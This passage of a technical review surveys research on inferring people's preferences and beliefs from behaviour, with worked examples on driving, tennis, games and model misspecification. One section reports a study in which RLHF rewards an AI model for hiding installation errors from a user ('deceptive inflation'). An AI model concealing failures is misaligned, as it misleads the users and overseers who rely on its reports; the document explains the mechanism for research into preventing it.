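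Banerjee and colleagues created 1,000 drivers with weights on ice, cones and parked cars drawn at random between −50 and 50. They recorded 125 trips by each driver, five in each of 25 scenes, and tried to recover all three weights from the trips. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true weights over a wide range, but those for parked cars were much less accurate.

The paper's explanation is that the importance of parked cars outweighs any bias about them. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and forfeits the reward of 100 at the goal, so if a driver who overlooks a car would hit it half the time, noticing it is worth about 100. In the formula for a single object, a weight of −50 makes her log-odds of noticing the car 100 − 1 − 50 = 49, so she overlooks it about once in 2 × 10²¹ trips. With a weight of +50 she overlooks it even more rarely. Both drivers notice the car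 on all 125 trips, so the likelihood is flat, with every weight from −50 to +50 making the observed trips almost equally probable.

Unlimited data would separate the two weights, but no observer could ever collect enough trips in that scene.

Scenes with different stakes help. The table shows how often drivers with three different weights would notice a parked car, ignoring discounting and the small cost of steering round it. ("Always" and "never" allow for exceptions rarer than one in a billion billion.)

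| What happens if she overlooks or notices the car | Value of noticing it | Weight −50 | Weight 0 | Weight +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she overlooks it, she hits it half the time | 100 | Always | Always | Always |
| If she overlooks it, she hits it a quarter of the time | 50 | 27% | Always | Always |
| If she overlooks it, she hits it one time in a hundred | 2 | Never | 73% | Always |
| If she notices it, she swerves and hits another car she has missed a quarter of the time | −50 | Never | Never | 27% |

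A scene is informative about a weight only if the value of noticing the object nearly cancels that weight. If her log-odds of noticing the object are above 5, she misses it less than once in a hundred trips, and if they are below −5, she notices it less than once in a hundred. To measure a strong tendency to ignore parked cars, the observer therefore needs scenes in which overlooking one is fairly dangerous. A strong tendency to look for them requires scenes in which noticing one does harm, and those are harder to find. In every case, noticing the car must also change the path she takes.

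Bias is easier to measure for cones and ice because they usually matter less. The penalty for hitting a cone is only 10, so a driver with a weight of −50 on cones will regularly drive into them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to make roads safer, because a driver will notice the objects that matter most despite a considerable bias, and her ordinary driving will contain little evidence of it.

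### A test with recorded traffic

The second test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings. Banerjee and colleagues chose scenes in which one vehicle had to interact closely with others, for example by giving way, changing lanes or joining a motorway. A simulated driver controlled that vehicle, while the others followed their recorded paths.

In the driving simulator, they couldn't calculate the best policy for every construal as they had on the grid, so they took one policy that had already learned to drive there and hid some of the vehicles from it. In one motorway scene, the policy could pass a slower car safely with every vehicle visible, and it did almost as well with only the car in front visible. With only a vehicle behind visible, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

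Every construal contained exactly one other vehicle, so a scene with 15 other vehicles has 15 construals instead of the 32,768 that allowing any combination would give. The ten scenes had 166 construals in total, and estimating all their values, using 40 simulated trips per construal, took an hour. The simplification also removes part of the theory, because the number of objects in a construal can't affect which one the driver chooses if all construals are the same size. Real drivers often have to watch several vehicles at once.

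The three biases now depended on a vehicle's position and movement relative to the driver, rather than on the kind of object. One depended on the angle between the driver's heading and the direction from her to the vehicle, another on the angle between their headings, and the third on whether the vehicle was moving towards her or away.

The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights on these three features. For each driver they drew eight construals in each of the ten scenes, giving 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving. They recovered the weights reliably from this data. They chose this amount after testing between 1.5 and 75 minutes of data with 30 sets of weights and finding that the error levelled off at around 12 minutes.

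Twelve minutes is impressively short, but the researchers had selected scenes with moments in which overlooking another vehicle could be disastrous, and most driving contains few such moments.

In both tests, the observer knew the reward and which biases a driver might have, and the drivers chose their construals by the same rule the observer used to interpret their behaviour. The tests therefore show that the calculation can recover biases when the theory is true, but they don't show that the theory describes real drivers. The recordings contained human driving, but the biases belonged to simulated drivers. Banerjee and colleagues call a test on human behaviour an important next step.

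### Whether a different reward could explain the same driving

An observer might not need a theory of attention if adjusting the reward could explain the same behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in one scene on the grid, with 100 trips by a driver whose weights were −10 on ice, +10 on cones and 0 on parked cars.

They then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a model of a driver who sees everything. Her reward was the true reward plus a possible bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between two cones. The procedure could also adjust her discount factor, how closely her choices followed their value, and how often she acted completely at random.

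Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. One likely reason is that a driver who enjoys ice still knows it is slippery and allows for what she might slide into, whereas a driver who hasn't noticed the ice doesn't.

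The comparison covered only a few rewards, so the failure of two bonuses doesn't show that every reward would fail. The earlier proofs about a single environment showed that, under the Boltzmann rule, some reward always matches how often the driver takes each action in each state.

A stronger argument follows from Banerjee and colleagues' model, though they don't make it. A driver in the model keeps the same construal for a whole trip, which links her actions at different points along the way. Suppose she passes two icy patches on her way to work and can avoid each by taking a side road that rejoins the main road before the next patch. On half of all mornings her construal includes ice, and she crosses each patch 10% of the time. When it doesn't include ice, she crosses each patch 90% of the time.

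Overall she crosses each patch on half of mornings, but she crosses both on 41% of mornings (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81), goes round both on another 41%, and crosses just one on 18%. A policy that depends only on the current state can match the rate at each patch, but it makes the choice at the second patch independent of the choice at the first. Under that policy, she would cross both patches on 25% of mornings and just one on 50%. If the driver follows the Boltzmann rule, every reward for states and actions leads to a policy of this kind, so no such reward can remove the difference.

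This argument depends on the driver's attention staying the same from one patch to the next. If she looked at the road again before each patch, her two choices would be independent, and a suitable reward could reproduce them. Banerjee and colleagues fixed the construal for simplicity and suggest that future work let it change during a trip. Ho and colleagues had already extended their own model to let people revise their construals as they planned.

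A link between the two choices would not prove that attention was responsible, either. It would show that something varies from morning to morning but stays the same throughout each trip, and that could equally be her mood. A driver who sees the ice every day but feels reckless on half of those days could produce the same percentages. To tell which it was, an observer would have to look for signs that she knew the ice was there, such as crossing only where a slide would be harmless.

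## Can preferences and misperceptions be inferred together?

Banerjee and colleagues could measure a simulated driver's inattention to ice because they already knew what she wanted. In most inverse reinforcement learning, the observer instead assumes he knows what the agent believes and infers what it wants. On the pessimistic view, behaviour can't reveal both, so the observer must always assume one of them. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out how little he needs to assume.

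### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

Professional tennis is useful for inferring beliefs because there is little doubt about what the players want. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assigned a server a reward of 1 for winning the game he is serving and 0 for losing it. He can serve to the receiver's left, to the right or straight at the body. For each direction, he has a belief about how likely the serve is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. Given these beliefs, one can work back from the end of the game to find which serve he should think best. The researchers looked for beliefs that would explain the directions top players chose, and compared those beliefs with the players' real chances.

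Knowing the reward isn't enough to identify a player's beliefs. The model distinguishes 298 situations, defined by the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and where the last two first serves went. With three serve directions, a player's choices supply two free numbers per situation, or 596 in all, but describing his beliefs takes 1,788. Anderson and colleagues therefore assumed that beliefs vary across situations in a regular way that 32 numbers can describe.

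In all ten pairings of elite players that the study examined most closely, the server could have won more games by choosing his directions better. Nadal won about 71% of his service games against Djokovic, and the best choices would have raised this to about 92% if Djokovic hadn't adapted. Small improvements on each point can win many more games. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games. Anderson and colleagues mainly blame false beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, not an inability to work out the best serve.

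But the beliefs they inferred depend on how far ahead they assumed the server was planning. They assumed in turn that he maximises his chance of winning the serve, the point and the whole game. The table shows how often he would expect to win a service game under the beliefs inferred in each case.

| Server and receiver | Games he really won | If he plans for the serve | If he plans for the point | If he plans for the game |
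|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 82% | 82% | 76% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

If the players plan for the whole game, most of them must be far too pessimistic. The model that assumes this fitted best for only one of the ten servers, Djokovic against Nadal. A model of planning for the point fitted best for four servers, and a model of planning for the serve fitted best for three. For the other two, a purely descriptive model did better than all three planning models.

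Yet the whole-game version reproduced Federer's choices against Djokovic almost exactly. It did badly overall because the method uses the same 32 numbers to explain both where players served and which points they won, so it penalises models that imply beliefs far from the real chances. Someone who accepts that great players badly underrate themselves could still argue that they plan for the whole game. Knowing the reward lets us separate belief from value, but separating belief from foresight also requires assuming that the players' beliefs are roughly right.

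The reward may not be entirely known either. A server with two more sets to play might hold back his best serve so that his opponent doesn't learn to expect it, and an analyst whose model rewards only winning the current game would interpret this as a false belief.

There may also be less error to explain than the study suggests. In theory, a server who mixes his directions well should win equally often with each. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's results fit this prediction very closely. Anderson and colleagues think they found larger differences because they accounted for the direction of earlier serves. When they left out earlier serves, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of their ten pairings.

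Tennis players' own accounts may not match the beliefs that explain their serves. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players named targets that were too aggressive, but their serves centred on points much closer to the best targets. An observer who saw only the serves would conclude that these players judged the risks fairly well.

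### Beliefs learned in one task and used in another

Outside sport, an observer rarely knows what someone wants, but he may be able to set her a task in which he does. The gloomy driver from earlier puts the chance of a crash, *p*, at 0.4 and would lose only *L* = 5 in one. From her own trips, the observer can infer only that *pL* = 2. Suppose she also plays a driving game in which she loses 2 points for taking the side road and 10 for crashing, and each point is worth one unit to her. If she crosses the ice 12% of the time, her log-odds of crossing are −2, so 2 − 10*p* = −2 and *p* is 0.4. The observer can then divide the 2 inferred from her own trips by 0.4 to find that *L* is 5.

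Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that a person follows the Boltzmann rule, but plans with her subjective dynamics p̂ instead of the true transition probabilities. The value she gives an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

In the training tasks the observer knows *r*, so he can search for the p̂ that makes her actions most probable. He then uses the same p̂ to infer her reward in a new task.

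A single training task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs. If she always steers towards the same target, her actions fit the belief that whatever she does will take her there. When the target moves, her actions change, and one set of beliefs has to explain all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting p̂ to outcomes that some action could really produce. This made the estimates more accurate when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

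In a simulated grid world, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used beliefs learned from other tasks. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their own method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

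They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where each player expected a button to send the craft and fired whichever thruster would send it there. Players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

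These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but are weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, even someone who understood the physics. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but find it too hard to plan with.

The method assumes that beliefs stay the same across tasks. The gloomy driver might think that ice in a game is less slippery than ice on a road, or might pay more attention when she is playing for points. If she believed the chance of a crash was 0.4 in the game but 0.1 on the road, the observer would estimate her loss from a crash as 5 when it was 20.

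### Priors over wants and beliefs

With no task in which he knows the reward, an observer can still decide in advance which combinations of wants and beliefs are plausible. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by her utilities, her initial beliefs, the noise in her choices, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she foresees her own temptations. If θ stands for one combination of all these and *a* for her actions, then

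$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

*P*(θ) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to that combination before he saw her do anything.

In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop on the way. She may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, she may have been avoiding a shorter route that would have tempted her with doughnuts, or she may have taken the long route by chance. The calculation shows how these explanations depend on one another, but not which is correct. If she was confident the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route isn't evidence of how much she likes them.

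In another example, someone eats at a doughnut shop on her first and third trips and at a café on her second. She seems to have gone out of her way to avoid the doughnuts on the second trip, so a model that allows for temptation gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model without temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's 59% with the judgements of 50 people, 54% of whom thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Even close agreement would have shown only that the model reasons as people do, and both could be wrong about her.

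When two explanations predict the same behaviour, *P*(*a* | θ) is the same for both, so only the prior can favour one over the other. The observer needs evidence other than that behaviour to support the prior.

Part of that evidence can come from what the person was in a position to see. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) builds on a model that Baker and colleagues published in 2017, in which an observer infers someone's goal *g* and belief *b* together. For a single action in a situation *s* that the observer can see for himself, it amounts to

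$$P(g, b \mid a, s) \propto P(g)\,P(b \mid s)\,P(a \mid b, g)$$

The term *P*(*b* | *s*) is the probability that someone in that situation would hold that belief.

Suppose that half of all drivers are reckless and always cross the ice, and the other half cross only if they haven't noticed it. In daylight, drivers notice the ice 90% of the time. A driver who crosses then is either reckless (0.5) or a careful driver who missed the ice (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), so the chance that she is reckless is 91%. At night, drivers notice the ice only 20% of the time, so the second probability rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the chance that she is reckless falls to 56%, which makes crossing much weaker evidence of recklessness than it is in daylight.

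This separates wants from beliefs only because the observer already knows how often people notice ice in each kind of light. The 2024 paper goes further and assumes that the person knows everything about her surroundings and only the observer is uncertain. An observer who couldn't see the road could then learn from a careful driver's detour that there was ice on it.

*MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of how well AI systems reason about other minds, avoids the problem by fixing either a person's goal or his beliefs in each question. Some questions name an object that the person might be looking for and ask whether he believes it is in the container he is about to open. Others ask which goal fits what he seems to believe.

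### An overlooked shortcut

Rane and colleagues try to infer what someone wants and what she has overlooked from her movements alone. In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through some that are unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows they are unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

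Their solution is to infer her reward function *R* together with T̃, the transition probabilities in her construal, from her path ζ:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by using the true transition probabilities *T* instead. Suppose he works out one policy under each assumption and follows both in the real world. The difference in their value is at most

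$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\sum_{s'}\bigl|T(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\bigr|$$

where |*R*|^max is the size of the largest reward. The limit rises with the size of Alice's mistake, and it rises steeply as γ approaches 1. If γ is 0.9 and someone believes that a road is clear when it has a one in ten chance of putting her in the ditch, the sum is 0.2 and the limit is 18 times the largest reward. For an unlocked door that she believes is locked, the sum is 2 and the limit is 180 times the largest reward. But when γ is 0.9, the values of two policies can never differ by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the formula says nothing useful about a mistake as big as Alice's. It also gives only the most that an observer could lose, which is why Rane and colleagues turned to simulations to see whether he really would lose anything.

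They used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. The observer saw each simulated walker in three mazes. In one, she could reach the pink goal without using a notch. In the other two, a notch was the only way in. The table shows which goal each kind of walker would choose:

| Walker | Maze with an open path to pink | Two mazes where pink needs a notch |
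|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | Pink | Pink |
| Prefers pink, doesn't know about notches | Pink | Yellow |
| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | Yellow | Yellow |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't know about notches | Yellow | Yellow |

A walker who goes to pink once and yellow twice must prefer pink and not know about the notches. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that every walker knew about the notches, inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

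The maze with the open path makes this possible. In the other two mazes, a walker who doesn't know about notches behaves the same whether she wants pink or yellow. The observer might learn from a roundabout route that she hadn't noticed the notches, but not which goal she wanted. He needs at least one maze where not knowing about the notches doesn't affect what she can reach.

Even with all three mazes, the observer's answer depends on which rewards he considers. A walker who knows about the notches but hates squeezing through them would also go to pink once and yellow twice. Alice would make the same choices if she knew that the buildings were unlocked but felt uncomfortable walking through other people's property. Rane and colleagues rule out these explanations by considering only how much people value the two goals. They also assume that a walker's knowledge and preferences stay the same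 across mazes, and that the notches are the only thing she could have missed. They acknowledge that in real settings a person might overlook countless things.

In a further study, 100 people watched the same paths and judged what each walker wanted and whether she knew about the notches. For the walker who wanted pink but didn't know about the notches, 70% correctly inferred her preference, compared with 98% or 99% for the other three. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the ordinary one, though each correlation is based on only four walkers. Participants were also told that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that walkers always chose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can use these assumptions when given them, but not whether they would come up with them when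 watching a stranger.

### Learning the planner from data

All these methods start from a short list of mistakes a person might make. Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid such a list because a wrong one can be harmful. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. An observer whose list includes only a bias toward immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

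They replaced the list with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network can represent many ways of planning, and it learns from examples which one a person uses. It needs one of the two extra assumptions described earlier. If the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks, he trains the network on those, then holds it fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in the others. If he assumes that she is close to optimal, he keeps the network close to good planning while it learns her planner and her rewards together.

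Shah and colleagues tested simulated people with several kinds of bias. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed this benefit, so an observer usually did better with an exact planner that was slightly wrong about the person. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

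These 2019 results reflect the neural networks of the time as much as they reflect people. A better network would reduce the approximation error, but it would still need known rewards or near-optimal behaviour. Later work has often taken the middle course that Shah and colleagues recommended. Rane and colleagues (2023) and Banerjee and colleagues (2025) both took the general form of the planner from research on how people simplify problems, and inferred only a few details from behaviour.

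A person's bias can help an observer infer her preferences if the observer knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the observer can't infer her preference from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so the observer can.

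### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The problem also arises when people train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which evaluators compare pairs of outputs and a learning algorithm infers from their choices what to reward. If evaluators see everything that happened and follow the Boltzmann rule, unlimited comparisons identify how much they value each sequence of events, up to a constant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what happened.

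In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant tries to install some software. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or did nothing. Lang and colleagues assume that she judges each log by the average value of the events that could have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

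Suppose that she values an untouched system 5 more than a failure she can see, and a hidden failure 5 less. Suppose also that when she sees a log with no error, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is untouched and a 10% chance that a failure is hidden. On average, a clean log is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 more to her than one with an error, and with β = 1 she prefers it 98% of the time. An algorithm that ignores her beliefs assigns every clean log a value 4 higher than a log with a visible error. It therefore rewards the assistant for hiding failures, although she would much rather see them.

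Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the system makes its work look better than it is. They also describe *overjustification*, where it gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a system that performs worse than it could will show at least one of these faults.

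The algorithm would do better if it were given her beliefs, but that may not be enough. Let *x* be the value of an untouched system and *y* the value of a hidden failure, both relative to a visible one. Her choices show that 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 4. The true values, 5 and −5, satisfy this equation, but so do 4 and 4, which would make a hidden failure as good as an untouched system. Further comparisons of the same logs can't show which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues show that feedback always leaves a set of possible values, which they call the *ambiguity*. In some situations it contains only the true values, but in others it is so large that a system could fit all the feedback and still choose extremely badly.

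A second evaluator who had the same values but was more suspicious could help. If she thought an untouched system and a hidden failure were equally likely, she would be indifferent between a clean log and a visible error, so 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0. The two equations give *x* = 5 and *y* = −5. But the algorithm would need to know both evaluators' beliefs. If it didn't know that the first evaluator gave a hidden failure a 10% chance, her choices would also fit someone who valued an untouched system at 4 and had never imagined that an assistant could hide a failure.

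In some comparisons, the developers could instead show the first evaluator everything that happened. They could infer from her choices in those comparisons that *x* is 5 and *y* is −5, without assuming anything about her beliefs. They could then infer her beliefs from her choices between ordinary logs. If *q* is the probability she assigns to the system being untouched, then 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 4, so *q* = 0.9.

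## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong

The developers who inferred an evaluator's beliefs from her comparisons of logs had to assume that she chose by the Boltzmann rule. Nearly every method so far has relied on some rule of this kind, but no one chooses exactly as such a rule predicts. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. If small errors in the model of a person always led to only small errors in her inferred preferences, better psychology would steadily improve the inferences. But a small error in the model might also reverse the inferred preferences.

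### Errors that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when the observer assumes the wrong planner. Suppose the driver's true reward function is *R*\* and her real planner is *g*. The observer assumes a different planner, *f*, so he ends up with a reward function *R*ₕ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

How close the inferred reward *R*ₕ must be to the true reward *R*\* depends on how it will be used. A lenient standard requires only that the same policies be optimal under both. A strict standard requires both to rank all policies in the same order, which matters to anyone who can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

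Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann rule meets the lenient standard, leading to the right optimal policies, whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. Suppose going round the ice is better for the driver by 0.7, and she takes the wrong road one morning in ten however much is at stake. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will infer a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. This estimate is too large, but he will still recommend going round.

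By the strict standard, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β. Suppose the same driver passes two icy patches, and crossing is worse than going round by 0.1 at one and by 20 at the other. She wrongly crosses one time in ten at both, so the observer infers a difference of 2.2 at both. An assistant that relied on these estimates and could take the wheel at only one patch would have no basis for choosing the one where crossing is much worse.

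Even the lenient guarantee fails when someone makes a mistake more often than not. The driver, for example, dreads the ditch but crosses on most mornings because she wrongly thinks a crash is unlikely. Assuming perfect rationality is riskier still, because Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no error, even by the lenient standard.

### Small errors that can do great harm

Inference is more sensitive to errors in the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities. Almost any sensible model of the person predicts the same behaviour after potential shaping, which moves reward between the present and the future. Skalse and Abate prove that with such a model, any error in the discount factor can lead to a reward function with the wrong optimal policies, unless the person's actions have no effect on what happens next. They prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities.

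Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong the inferred reward function can be when the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong. To measure the distance between two reward functions, they remove the parts of each that can't affect its ranking of policies, then scale what remains to a standard size. Two reward functions that rank policies identically are at distance 0, two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1, and most pairs are close to 0.5. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

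A version of their example shows why. The driver can go straight to work, which is worth 0, or stop at a garage on the way. If she stops, she gets one reward immediately and another one step later, when she leaves and pays the bill.

| Reward for stopping | Reward on leaving | Value of stopping if γ = 0.90 | Value of stopping if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 91 | −100 | 1 | 0 |
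| 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

If her discount factor is 0.90, she stops 73% of the time with any of these rewards. Suppose her true rewards are those in the bottom row, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91. To explain her behaviour, he needs rewards that make stopping worth 1 at 0.91. Her true rewards make stopping worth −9 at that discount factor, so the two reward functions rank the routes in opposite orders.

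Errors about the odds work the same way when the reward depends on how an action turns out. A driver who gets 100 for crossing safely and −900 for crashing is indifferent to crossing if she puts the chance of a crash at 10%. At 11%, the same rewards make crossing worth −10. Skalse and Abate also describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, slip diagonally up and right, or slip diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both make trying to move right worth 1 on average. If the ground stops being slippery, trying to move right is still worth 1 under the first reward function but −1 under the second.

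The damage at the garage occurs only when the rewards are enormous and almost cancel out. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of stopping by a hundredth of the reward on leaving, so if no reward could be larger than 10, the value would change by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the observer must then be sure he hasn't excluded the true reward.

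The theorem also uses a single discount factor to evaluate both reward functions. An observer who plans with the same wrong discount factor he used to infer the reward will still find the driver's best action on the roads where he watched her, because the error in the reward offsets the error in the discount factor. The errors no longer offset each other when he corrects the discount factor or applies the reward to different roads.

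Another of their theorems shows that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good inference from a slightly inaccurate policy, such as one estimated from limited data. A driver who crosses 50.1% of the time and one who crosses 49.9% of the time prefer opposite roads, and an observer could easily mistake one for the other. Neither driver would lose much by taking the wrong road, but the mistake still counts as a large error because the measure of distance scales every reward function to the same size.

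### When impatience changes with time

So far the discount factor has been constant, but experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* sets how impatient the person is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home has a reward of 0.

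Suppose Clare has these rewards and *k* = 1. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems better than going home. Once she has bought it and is about to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only discounting at a constant rate rules out such reversals.

Skalse and Abate define three ways to act on such preferences. A *resolute* person keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* person makes a new plan at every step and wrongly expects to follow it, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home and never buys it. If people discounted at a constant rate, all three would behave alike.

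Each type also has a noisy version that follows a form of the Boltzmann rule. If Clare is naïve and β is 1, her log-odds are 1 for buying the membership and −1 for exercising, so she buys 73% of the time and, once she has bought, exercises 27% of the time. Tom is also naïve and discounts as Clare does. He enjoys signing up for things, so buying gives him a reward of 1. Exercising gives him a reward of −1 and no later benefit. His log-odds are also 1 and −1, so he behaves exactly as Clare does.

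A friend might judge what is best for them by what they would choose with a constant discount factor of, say, 0.9. Clare should then buy the membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, while Tom should buy it and go home. The friend can't tell from their behaviour which of them would be better off exercising.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is almost universal in settings where every sequence of decisions must end. For each of the three types and for any reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a constant discount factor. The theorem's only exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches that constant factor. This holds even when the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and which type she is. In practice he would know less, since the paper leaves open which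 type best describes people. Judging Clare by a constant discount factor also requires a normative assumption, because nothing in her behaviour shows that her patient plans represent her better than her impatient ones.

### When a better model gives a better answer

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions can vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel can, for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behaviour is very close to the observer's model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. Such worst cases may be rare, because the person would have to be abnormally fond of exactly the angles the observer happened to record, and not of slightly different ones.

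They then look for a condition that excludes such people. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. If θ\* stands for the true parameters of the reward and θ̃ for the inferred ones, this condition implies that

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

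The term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions π̃ are from the person's real behaviour π\*, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. The limit on the squared error is proportional to this divergence, so it falls as the model's predictions improve.

Hong and colleagues' results rest on different assumptions from Skalse and Abate's, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes the ambiguity behind the garage example. They also measure error by the difference between the reward functions' parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can have similar parameters yet rank policies in opposite orders.

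The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that an error in the discount factor can increase the divergence only up to a limit proportional to the error and to the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 4.4. The divergence is only about 0.5 when a driver crosses half the time and the model predicts 90%.

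Their experiments are more encouraging, as small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward in every simulation. On three grids, the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a Lunar Lander game, they had false beliefs about the thrusters or had not finished learning to play. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. As they mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the inferred reward became more accurate.

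These tests were fairly easy, because each had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. In the test with real players, the model also improved by moving directly towards the players' behaviour. A psychologist who corrects one bias at a time can't be sure of getting closer to real behaviour, because correcting only one of two offsetting biases can make the predictions worse.

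### Biases that reveal preferences

*Human irrationality*, which gave the earlier example of the optimist near a hole, also tests how often a bias helps an observer who models it correctly. It simulates eight kinds of departure from rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and noise, in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the exact bias and saw 30 actions, seven of the eight could, at some strength, reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

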